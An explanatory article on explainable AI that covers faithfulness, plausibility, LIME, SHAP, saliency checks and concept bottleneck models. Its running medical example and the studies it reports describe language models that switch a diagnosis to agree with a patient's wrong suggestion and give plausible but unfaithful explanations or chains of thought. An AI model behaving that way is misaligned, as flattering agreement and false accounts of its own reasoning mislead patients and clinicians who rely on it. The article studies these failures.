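# Machine-learning systems that explain their own outputs: methods, evaluation and the case for funding the research

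## What it means for a system to explain its own output

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. The need for it grew with neural networks. A person can follow a decision tree, a series of simple questions, from top to bottom, but a large neural network computes its output from billions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing systems, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's inner workings can be presented in terms a human understands. It adds that the field has no agreed technical definition. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reports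 that only 56 of the 105 studies it reviewed defined explainability, even implicitly.

In a medical example from Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability*, a language model reads a patient's message and answers that the patient has acid reflux, and the user asks why. The model in Li's example also tends to change its answer to match the user's suggestions, even when the clinical evidence points elsewhere. To add some details to the example, suppose the patient describes a burning chest pain that comes on when climbing stairs and fades with rest, and adds that it is probably acid reflux. The model answers acid reflux when the message includes that last remark, and angina, a heart condition, when it doesn't. Deleting the word "burning" changes neither answer.

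The model might reply that burning chest pain is a typical sign of acid reflux. This is medically sound and most patients would accept it, but it is a false explanation of the model's answer, which did not depend on the burning. Li's example of a true reply is "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer."

Real models behave like this. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding new symptoms. On average, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the patient's idea was close to the right answer. The two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, still switched in 10.7% and 15.7% of those closer cases. The experiment measured diagnoses, not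 explanations, but one of its controls complicates Li's true reply. A patient who only voiced doubt, without naming an illness, changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who pushed one. The disagreement itself may therefore make a model drop its first answer, with the suggestion determining which illness replaces it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation is a statement, score or diagram offered as the reason a system gave a particular output. Both replies above are explanations, including the false one, and they are self-explanations because the model that made the diagnosis wrote them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the output, such as a program that deletes the patient's words one at a time and scores each word by how far the diagnosis shifts. Beyer and colleagues define explanation more narrowly.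 They exclude rankings of input features, since the reader still has to work out how those features led to the result. Only 24 of their 105 studies met their definition of self-explainability.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what caused the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that researchers often confuse the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying reasons are the model's real ones. Plausibility depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay person while a doctor sees the flawed reasoning behind it. A cardiologist would probably doubt the burning-pain reply,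 since pain on the stairs suggests a heart problem.

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the system will do on other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it in two ways. In forward simulation, people studied explained examples and then predicted the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the output and an explanation, then predicted the output for a changed version of that input, called a counterfactual. For the reflux model, one counterfactual would be the same input without the patient's remark.

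An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. The burning-pain reply is plausible to the patient but unfaithful, and an observer who believed it would wrongly expect the diagnosis to stay the same if the remark were deleted. Lyu and colleagues suggest an extreme case of an explanation that is faithful but has neither of the other properties, which is a copy of all the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The copy includes everything that produced the diagnosis, but it would convince nobody, and no reader could predict anything from it.

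An explanation can be simulatable without being convincing or true. Suppose the model's explanation is that it always picks the last illness mentioned in the message. No doctor would accept word order as grounds for a diagnosis. The explanation is also false, because moving the patient's own theory to the top of the message doesn't change the answer. But patients usually put their theory at the end, so an observer who applied the rule would predict most of the model's answers correctly.

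In an experiment, Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 trained students and also asked them to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation, where the students had to say what the model would output for an altered input.

### How a language model produces an answer and a reason

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. It first converts the input into a list of numbers, *h*. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies that list by a table of weights *W*, adds a second list *b*, and applies a simple nonlinear function *f* to produce the next list, *f*(*Wh* + *b*). These intermediate lists are called activations. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each of several illnesses. Software sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the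 network's output with the desired one, calculating which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusting the weights slightly.

A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process produces both the diagnosis and the reply to "why?". When the reply begins, the text contains the patient's message, the words "acid reflux" and the question, and the network continues it with something probable. In medical writing, a symptom usually follows "because", so the reply will probably name one. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the reply depends on whatever led to the diagnosis.

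Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, so a self-explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. Li argues that a model has direct access to its own computations and that training could teach it to describe them, perhaps better than another model could with the same resources (she calls this advantage privileged access). She agrees that current models' explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, which leaves open how much training could improve them.

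Developers usually train a language model on a large body of general text and then adjust it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical cases with their diagnoses. It can change how much a patient's opinion affects the model's diagnosis. In the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, the general model Gemma-3-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations where the patient pushed a close but wrong answer, compared with 48.3% for MedGemma-27B, a related model fine-tuned for medicine. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an output, a scoring rule or a second model assigns it a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. This method doesn't require example answers.

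Either method can make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. Lyu and colleagues note that training on explanations written by people optimises directly for plausibility only. A person who explains why a case looks like reflux is describing the case, without knowing what happened inside the network. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness if the people or models assigning rewards score replies higher for agreeing with the user.

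Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Because its tokens become part of the input, a chain of thought can influence the diagnosis, while a reason written afterwards cannot. But the answer does not have to follow from it. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models on four medical benchmarks. On average, for 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits to a question, the reasoning did not reflect the new evidence and the answer did not change. Two clinicians judged that nearly all the edits behind this figure left the original answer defensible, so an unchanged answer was often not a mistake. It is more worrying that the reasoning did not reflect the new evidence. Deliberately corrupting the chain also left accuracy roughly unchanged.

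A chain of thought can still contain things that the final reply leaves out. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a single misleading sentence to medical questions, either a made-up piece of evidence or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. Depending on the model and the type of sentence, 2 to 19% of chains of thought and 10 to 93% of final responses did not mention it. The bare assertion, the closest match to the reflux patient's remark, was missing from at least 73% of final responses in every model. Unlike the patient's remark, though, these sentences had no stated source. Attributing the assertion to the patient removed most of its effect, which fell from 53 percentage points to 4 for GPT-5.4. A single remark from a patient may therefore have much less effect than the repeated insistence that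 Manoranjan and colleagues tested.

### Measuring faithfulness without a list of true reasons

The reflux example stipulates the true cause, but nobody has a list of true causes for a real model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot supply one, because a person who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong would not need them. A correct diagnosis also does not prove that the stated reason is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often came with lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones.

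Every test of faithfulness therefore puts something observable in place of the true reason. There are four main substitutes:

- A changed input: the experimenter edits the patient's message, for instance by deleting the remark about reflux, and checks whether the diagnosis moves as the explanation implies it should.
- A changed activation: the experimenter leaves the message alone and alters the numbers inside the network that seem to carry the remark.
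- A prediction: an observer reads the explanation and tries to foresee the model's answers to other messages, which gives a simulatability score.
- A planted cause: the experimenter arranges in advance for a known factor to drive the answer, and checks whether the explanation identifies it.

Changing the input is the simplest of these, and a model can even propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured how often a model's suggested edit flipped its answer, and found that the rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. However, edits can mislead. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", deleting either adjective leaves the verdict negative, so a test that removes one word at a time would find that neither matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma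 can change a language model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. One flipped diagnosis therefore proves little, and an experimenter would want many runs with and without the patient's remark, plus some edits that should not matter for comparison.

Changing a model's activations avoids rewriting the text. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model had to fill the gap in "The man that they see [blank] here". Researchers altered the model's activations to represent the gap as part of the clause "that they see". This raised the probability of "are" relative to "is", which suggests that the model uses sentence structure to choose the verb. However, an altered activation may be one that no real sentence would produce, and erasing one feature can damage others.

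Self-explanations have had some of their better results on prediction tests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model studied helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can pass such a test by giving away the answer, or by citing something that only accompanies the real cause, as the "last illness in the message" rule does. When people make the predictions, a wrong one may only mean that they did not understand the explanation.

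Experimenters can know the reason for a model's output only if they planted the cause themselves. One design in the survey by Lyu and colleagues starts with film reviews and assigns the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, so that nothing in the text predicts them. The researchers then change every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model that then labels the reviews perfectly must be using the articles, so an explanation that credits the word "wonderful" is wrong. However, an explanation method that detects such an obvious cause may still miss a subtle one.

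Lyu and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of test, because many tests check only a necessary condition for faithfulness, so an explanation can pass and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation loses information when it simplifies the model. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and inputs. For the reflux model, that would mean measuring how often its stated reasons are faithful, and for which patients.

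### Where an explanation can come from

An explanation can come from a procedure outside the model, from the model's structure, or from the model's own words. An outside procedure, such as the word-deleting program, works on a finished model without changing it. That program would give the patient's remark a high score and "burning" a score near zero. The doctor would still have to interpret those scores, and the method has the weaknesses that come with changing inputs.

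Structure means building the model so that people can read its steps. A diagnostic model might first score a fixed list of symptoms and then compute the diagnosis from those scores alone. Lyu and colleagues describe systems that turn the question of whether a picture shows more donuts than bagels into a small program that counts each kind and compares the counts. The steps may not do what their names suggest. Training may produce a comparing step that gives the answer without using the counts, and researchers have found failures of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. In the symptom-scoring model, the patient's remark could still raise the score for heartburn.

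The model's own words are the easiest explanation to get, because a user only has to ask, but they have the weakest guarantee of accuracy. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat them as arguments to weigh, not as reports of how the model reached its answer. A doctor could weigh the burning-pain reply against the pain on the stairs, find it weak and order a heart test. That would help this patient, but the doctor still would not know that the model is likely to agree with the next doctor too.

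## LIME and SHAP, which score the inputs behind a prediction

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods that give each part of an input a score for its influence on one output. Researchers call the scored parts features and the set of scores a feature attribution. A feature can be a word, a patch of a picture or a column in a table. In their general forms, both methods only need to run the model on altered inputs, so they work on any model whose outputs can be recorded. They date from the 2010s, when most systems that needed explaining were classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels.

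### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply around one particular input. For the patient's message about burning chest pain, the procedure would go like this:

1. Perturb the input. A program makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
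2. Record the outputs. The program runs the model on every copy and notes the probability of acid reflux.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy that lacks two words counts for more than a copy that lacks twenty. The weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, which adds up one number for each word still present. The program chooses these numbers to make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. A limit on the number of words, such as ten, keeps the result readable.
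5. Read off the numbers, called coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence raised the probability of reflux.

Deleting several words at once helps with sentences like "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", where the prediction stays negative if only one adjective is removed. Some of LIME's copies lack both adjectives and are no longer classified as negative, so LIME gives both words some credit. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the benefit when they trained classifiers to use at most ten words per review, so that they knew which words each prediction used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect.

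LIME can also show that a model is right for bad reasons. One of the classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

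LIME's design gives it some weaknesses. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling makes the scores uncertain, so a second run can give a different explanation. The model may be too irregular for a linear fit, even close to the input. LIME also fails when its features can't express the reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a label that no set of picture patches can explain.

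### Shapley values and SHAP

The user of LIME has to choose *σ*, and another choice can give other scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted scores that follow from stated requirements. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In their version, called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The score of input *i* is

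*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *f*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the inputs in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The score is therefore the average change from adding *i*, taken over every possible order of the inputs.

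Suppose a model gives a loan application a score of 0.2 when it has neither the applicant's income nor their debt, 0.5 with income only, 0.3 with debt only and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

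Income gets 0.45 and debt gets 0.25. Together they make up the 0.7 difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three requirements. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also found a set of weights that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. With those weights, the linear fit for the loan model matches 0.2 and 0.9 exactly and weights the two cases in between equally. The fit then predicts 0.65 for income alone and 0.45 for debt alone, both 0.15 too high.

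The number of subsets doubles with every added input, so 20 inputs already give more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. SHAP programs usually approximate the scores by running the model on a sample of subsets.

The other difficulty is that most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from other data and averages the outputs. Lundberg and Lee define *f*(*S*) as the average over cases that match the known inputs, so an applicant's high income would affect which debts go into the average. But their approximation draws the missing values as if they were independent of the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes this discrepancy.

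In a linear example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the matching version scores an unused input as highly as one the model uses, because the two are correlated. The independent version avoids this, but it can run the model on combinations of inputs that almost never occur, such as an applicant with no income and a very large mortgage.

The result also depends on the baseline, the case or group that SHAP compares the input with. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline average. Suppose a loan model adds 0.01 for every $1,000 of income and the applicant earns $60,000. If the baseline is all applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, the score for income is +0.1. If it is approved applicants, who average $70,000, the score is −0.1. With a baseline of zero, it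 is +0.6. All three scores are correct, so a SHAP score means little unless the reader knows the baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) concludes that many different Shapley values exist despite the uniqueness proof, which leaves open choices such as the baseline.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation checks

A faster method for neural networks is to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when each input number changes slightly. For a picture, this gives every pixel a score, and a display of those scores is called a saliency map. The plain gradient can be close to zero for a pixel that matters if the output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real picture, then multiplying that average by the difference between the two images.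 SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while calculating the gradient.

Researchers at first judged these maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. In one check, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing general about the pictures, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

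Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of a picture using a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map after the researchers had randomised the weights. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps, so a map can evidently look convincing just because it traces the object's outline.

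*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in reply that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the pictures used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Failure on one set of pictures therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable on others. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since its map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

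### Deletion tests

A more direct test is to delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, or to keep only those features and check whether the output stays about the same. If the scores are faithful, deleting the top features should lower the output more than deleting others. However, deletion creates unnatural inputs. An image with patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail on it for that reason alone.

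Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs reduce a classifier's accuracy. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still held most of the information, so accuracy fell mainly because the first network had not been trained on pictures like them.

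The ROAR (remove and retrain) test deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. Deleting the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random. Deleting those chosen by two variants of these methods lowered it far more. Both variants scored 15 noisy copies of each picture, then either averaged the squared scores or took their variance.

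The most basic problem with retraining is that it tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. The new network may learn to use duplicate information that the original ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that it can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If the pixels that show a bird are removed, for example, the outline of the gap can still suggest a bird. Smoothness also seems to improve a method's result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one method's maps brought it level with the best performers, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness. This may partly explain the success of the two noise-based variants.

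Deleting words from a text raises the same objection, because a sentence with gaps is also unusual. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that altered texts should resemble the model's training data. A recent alternative is to train the model on text with gaps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe one such language model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so masks already stand for missing information in its training. The team works at the company that built the model, and the solution doesn't help with models trained in the usual way.

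### Disagreement and impossibility

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods. For a news-article classifier, they took the 11 highest-scoring words from each method. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on the scores of image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 on the scores of pixels. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, and 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method,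 or no way of deciding.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the linear loan model above, the gradient for income is always 0.01 per $1,000, while the SHAP score can be positive or negative depending on the baseline. A data scientist could choose between them based on what they want to know.

For some questions, though, SHAP scores give no reliable answer under any baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

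Suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives the applicant 0.7 and people in the baseline 0.5 on average. Completeness then fixes the score for income at +0.2. This score doesn't show whether earning a little more would help the applicant, because it depends only on the output at the applicant's income and the baseline average. The output could be rising, flat or falling at that income and the score would be the same. The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any two ways a sufficiently flexible model could behave near the applicant, there are two models that behave in those ways and have the same score for that input. In the worst case, a test based only on the scores therefore does no better than guessing.

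Trained networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The theorem doesn't cover simple models, and for a linear model all these methods give the right answer. The plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes to an input.

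The researchers recommend running the model on inputs with the changes that the user cares about. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs, but an applicant with one question about income needs only a few.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for inputs that carry overlapping information. If income and rent rise and fall together, two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on rent. Any fixed ranking of the two inputs would be wrong about one of the models, so a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves their order undecided. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason each time, even if every attribution were correct.

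### Attribution for large language models

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to adapt attribution to language models, which produce a long series of tokens rather than a classifier's single output. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most existing methods suit models that read a finished text, and that the linear approximations in these methods miss much of what happens during generation.

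Recent work applies these methods to narrower questions. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, use Shapley values to find which words in a supplied document support a particular name, year or number in the answer. They report accuracy 11 to 23% better than earlier methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares a wrong token with a plausible alternative and scores each part of the prompt by how much it raised the likelihood of one relative to the other. For the reflux model, this would show what favoured "reflux" over "angina" and ignore whatever made both illnesses likely.

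Other researchers report better scores on deletion tests. The gradient methods proposed in *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every rival method became much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread across many words. The developers of the winning methods produced these results and chose the comparisons.

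Tests of these methods can mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that one method can outscore another just because its altered prompts keep more of the original information, and proposes keeping that amount equal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations only check whether the scores add up to the change in output, which SHAP's scores do automatically. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing the sentences credited with an output had a limited effect under every method, because the language model, unlike a loan model, could write plausible text from memory. A small effect in such a test therefore doesn't prove that the attribution was wrong.

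*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model. Each feature was a pattern of activations that another network had extracted. The researchers changed each feature and measured the effect. SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, and almost none with its direction. The weights of a linear model predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP could therefore help a researcher choose which features to examine first, but not predict what changing them would do.

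Researchers can use less computation by asking a language model which input words were important to its output, or by training it to predict the effect of removing a word, but they then have to check its answers by actually removing words.

### What a list of scores leaves out

Even correct scores can hide how inputs work together. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.3 and debt alone adds 0.1, but both together add 0.7. The Shapley formula splits the extra 0.3 equally, so income scores 0.45 and debt scores 0.25. A second model with no interaction, in which income always adds 0.45 and debt always adds 0.25, would have the same scores. If the bank approved applications above 0.6, nobody could tell from the scores that income alone would be enough in the second model (0.65) but not in the first (0.5).

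Some versions of SHAP give a separate score to each pair of inputs, which would distinguish the two models. But a message of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

Scores for the input also leave out intermediate steps. If a user asks a language model for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Eiffel" and "currency" may both get high scores, but "France" cannot get one because it isn't in the question. When the model writes its steps down, a program can trace the prompt's influence through each generated token to the answer, as in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025). This method beat direct scoring in all 40 tests on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average, and by 16% on mathematics problems. The method's graph contains only written tokens, so it also leaves out "France" if the model works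 that out in its activations and never writes it.

Plans are even harder to detect from these scores. Before writing the first word of its reply, a model might plan to recommend a heart test and choose a reassuring opening to prepare the patient. Attribution could link that opening to "chest pain" in the message, but the scores would be the same if the model had learned to reassure anyone who mentions chest pain, without planning a recommendation.

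## Concept bottleneck models, which answer through named concepts

LIME and SHAP explain a trained model from outside, so their scores may not match what the model did. A concept bottleneck model uses its explanation to produce the answer. To identify a bird's species, for example, it first predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then computes the species from those concepts alone. Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

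### Two functions and three ways to train them

The first function, *g*, turns an input *x* into a score for each concept, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). The second function, *f*, turns those scores into the answer, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). Because *f* receives only the concept scores, the input can affect the answer only through them, which is why they are called a bottleneck. Each training example needs the right answer *y* and the right value of every concept *c*, so someone has to label the photographs with the birds' attributes as well as their species.

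Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two functions:

- Independent training teaches *g* to predict concepts from photographs and *f* to predict species from the true concepts. The function *f* meets *g*'s mistakes only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first and then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions, so *f* can adapt to them.
- Joint training adjusts both functions at once to make one sum over the training examples as small as possible:

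Σ [ *L*ᵧ(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*gⱼ*(*x*), *cⱼ*) ]

Here *L*ᵧ measures the error in the answer, *L*ⱼ measures the error in concept *j*, and *λ* sets how much the concept errors count. If *λ* is zero, training does not tie the scores to the named concepts, and the result is an ordinary network. As *λ* grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

### A correction that changes the answer

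In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues built a model that uses six concepts to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Its *f* is linear, so it adds up the weights of the detected concepts. In their example of a correction, the model misses the stripes on a bird's chest and names the wrong species. Suppose three of the concepts have the weights below, the other three are absent, and a positive total means Savannah.

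| Concept | Weight | Model's reading | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| White throat | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Answer | | Le Conte's | Savannah |

A person who can't tell these sparrows apart can still see the stripes, change the 0 to a 1 and get the right species. The correction also gives a counterfactual explanation that anyone can confirm by running *f* again: the model would have answered Savannah if it had detected stripes.

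Such a correction tests only the model. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model might use swelling to predict the severity of arthritis, even though causing swelling would not cause arthritis.

### Simulated and real corrections

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as the concepts. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error, which is roughly how far a typical prediction is from the correct grade.

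| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The researchers then had a program replace predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped considerably with the birds, but only after the program had corrected several groups of attributes. Independent models did best when every concept was corrected, because their *f* had been trained on true values. In a joint x-ray model with *λ* at only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, because the concept scores no longer matched the named concepts well. These results are an optimistic estimate of how much human corrections would help, since the program never made a mistake.

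Bogani and colleagues tested what happens when people can correct a model's concepts. In the sparrow task, participants were 73% accurate without help, 79% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they could also see and correct its concepts. The difference between 79% and 83% was not statistically significant. About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did so. Those who did were 86% accurate, which was significantly better than 79%, but they may simply have been more motivated.

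Correcting the concepts did not help in a second task, where participants looked for fraudulent emails and the concepts, such as "time pressure", were partly subjective. But seeing the concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, participants who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

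### Concepts supplied by other models

Labelling 112 attributes is expensive, so many recent versions get their concepts from other models. A language model receives the names of the classes and lists features that might distinguish them. A vision-language model, which represents pictures and phrases as comparable lists of numbers, then scores how well each picture matches each feature. Other versions first use a sparse concept layer to find recurring patterns in a network's activations, then name them. Either approach can produce wrong labels. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how uncertain a language model's concept labels are and takes this into account during training.

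A more serious problem is that the concepts may not matter at all. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found that several popular designs reached over 85% accuracy on photographs of 100 kinds of object even when the "concepts" were random strings such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud", and that terms from Roman law also worked.

The reason is that both *g* and *f* in these designs are linear. Suppose an earlier network has reduced a picture to two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the best score for "dog" is 3*a* + *b*. If "yeoxs" is *a* + *b* and "mdacdbud" is *a* − *b*, then *f* can compute 2(*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*), which equals 3*a* + *b*. With enough concepts, *f* can recover any linear score in this way, whatever the concepts are called. An explanation that credits "yeoxs" would describe the arithmetic accurately but be of no use to the reader.

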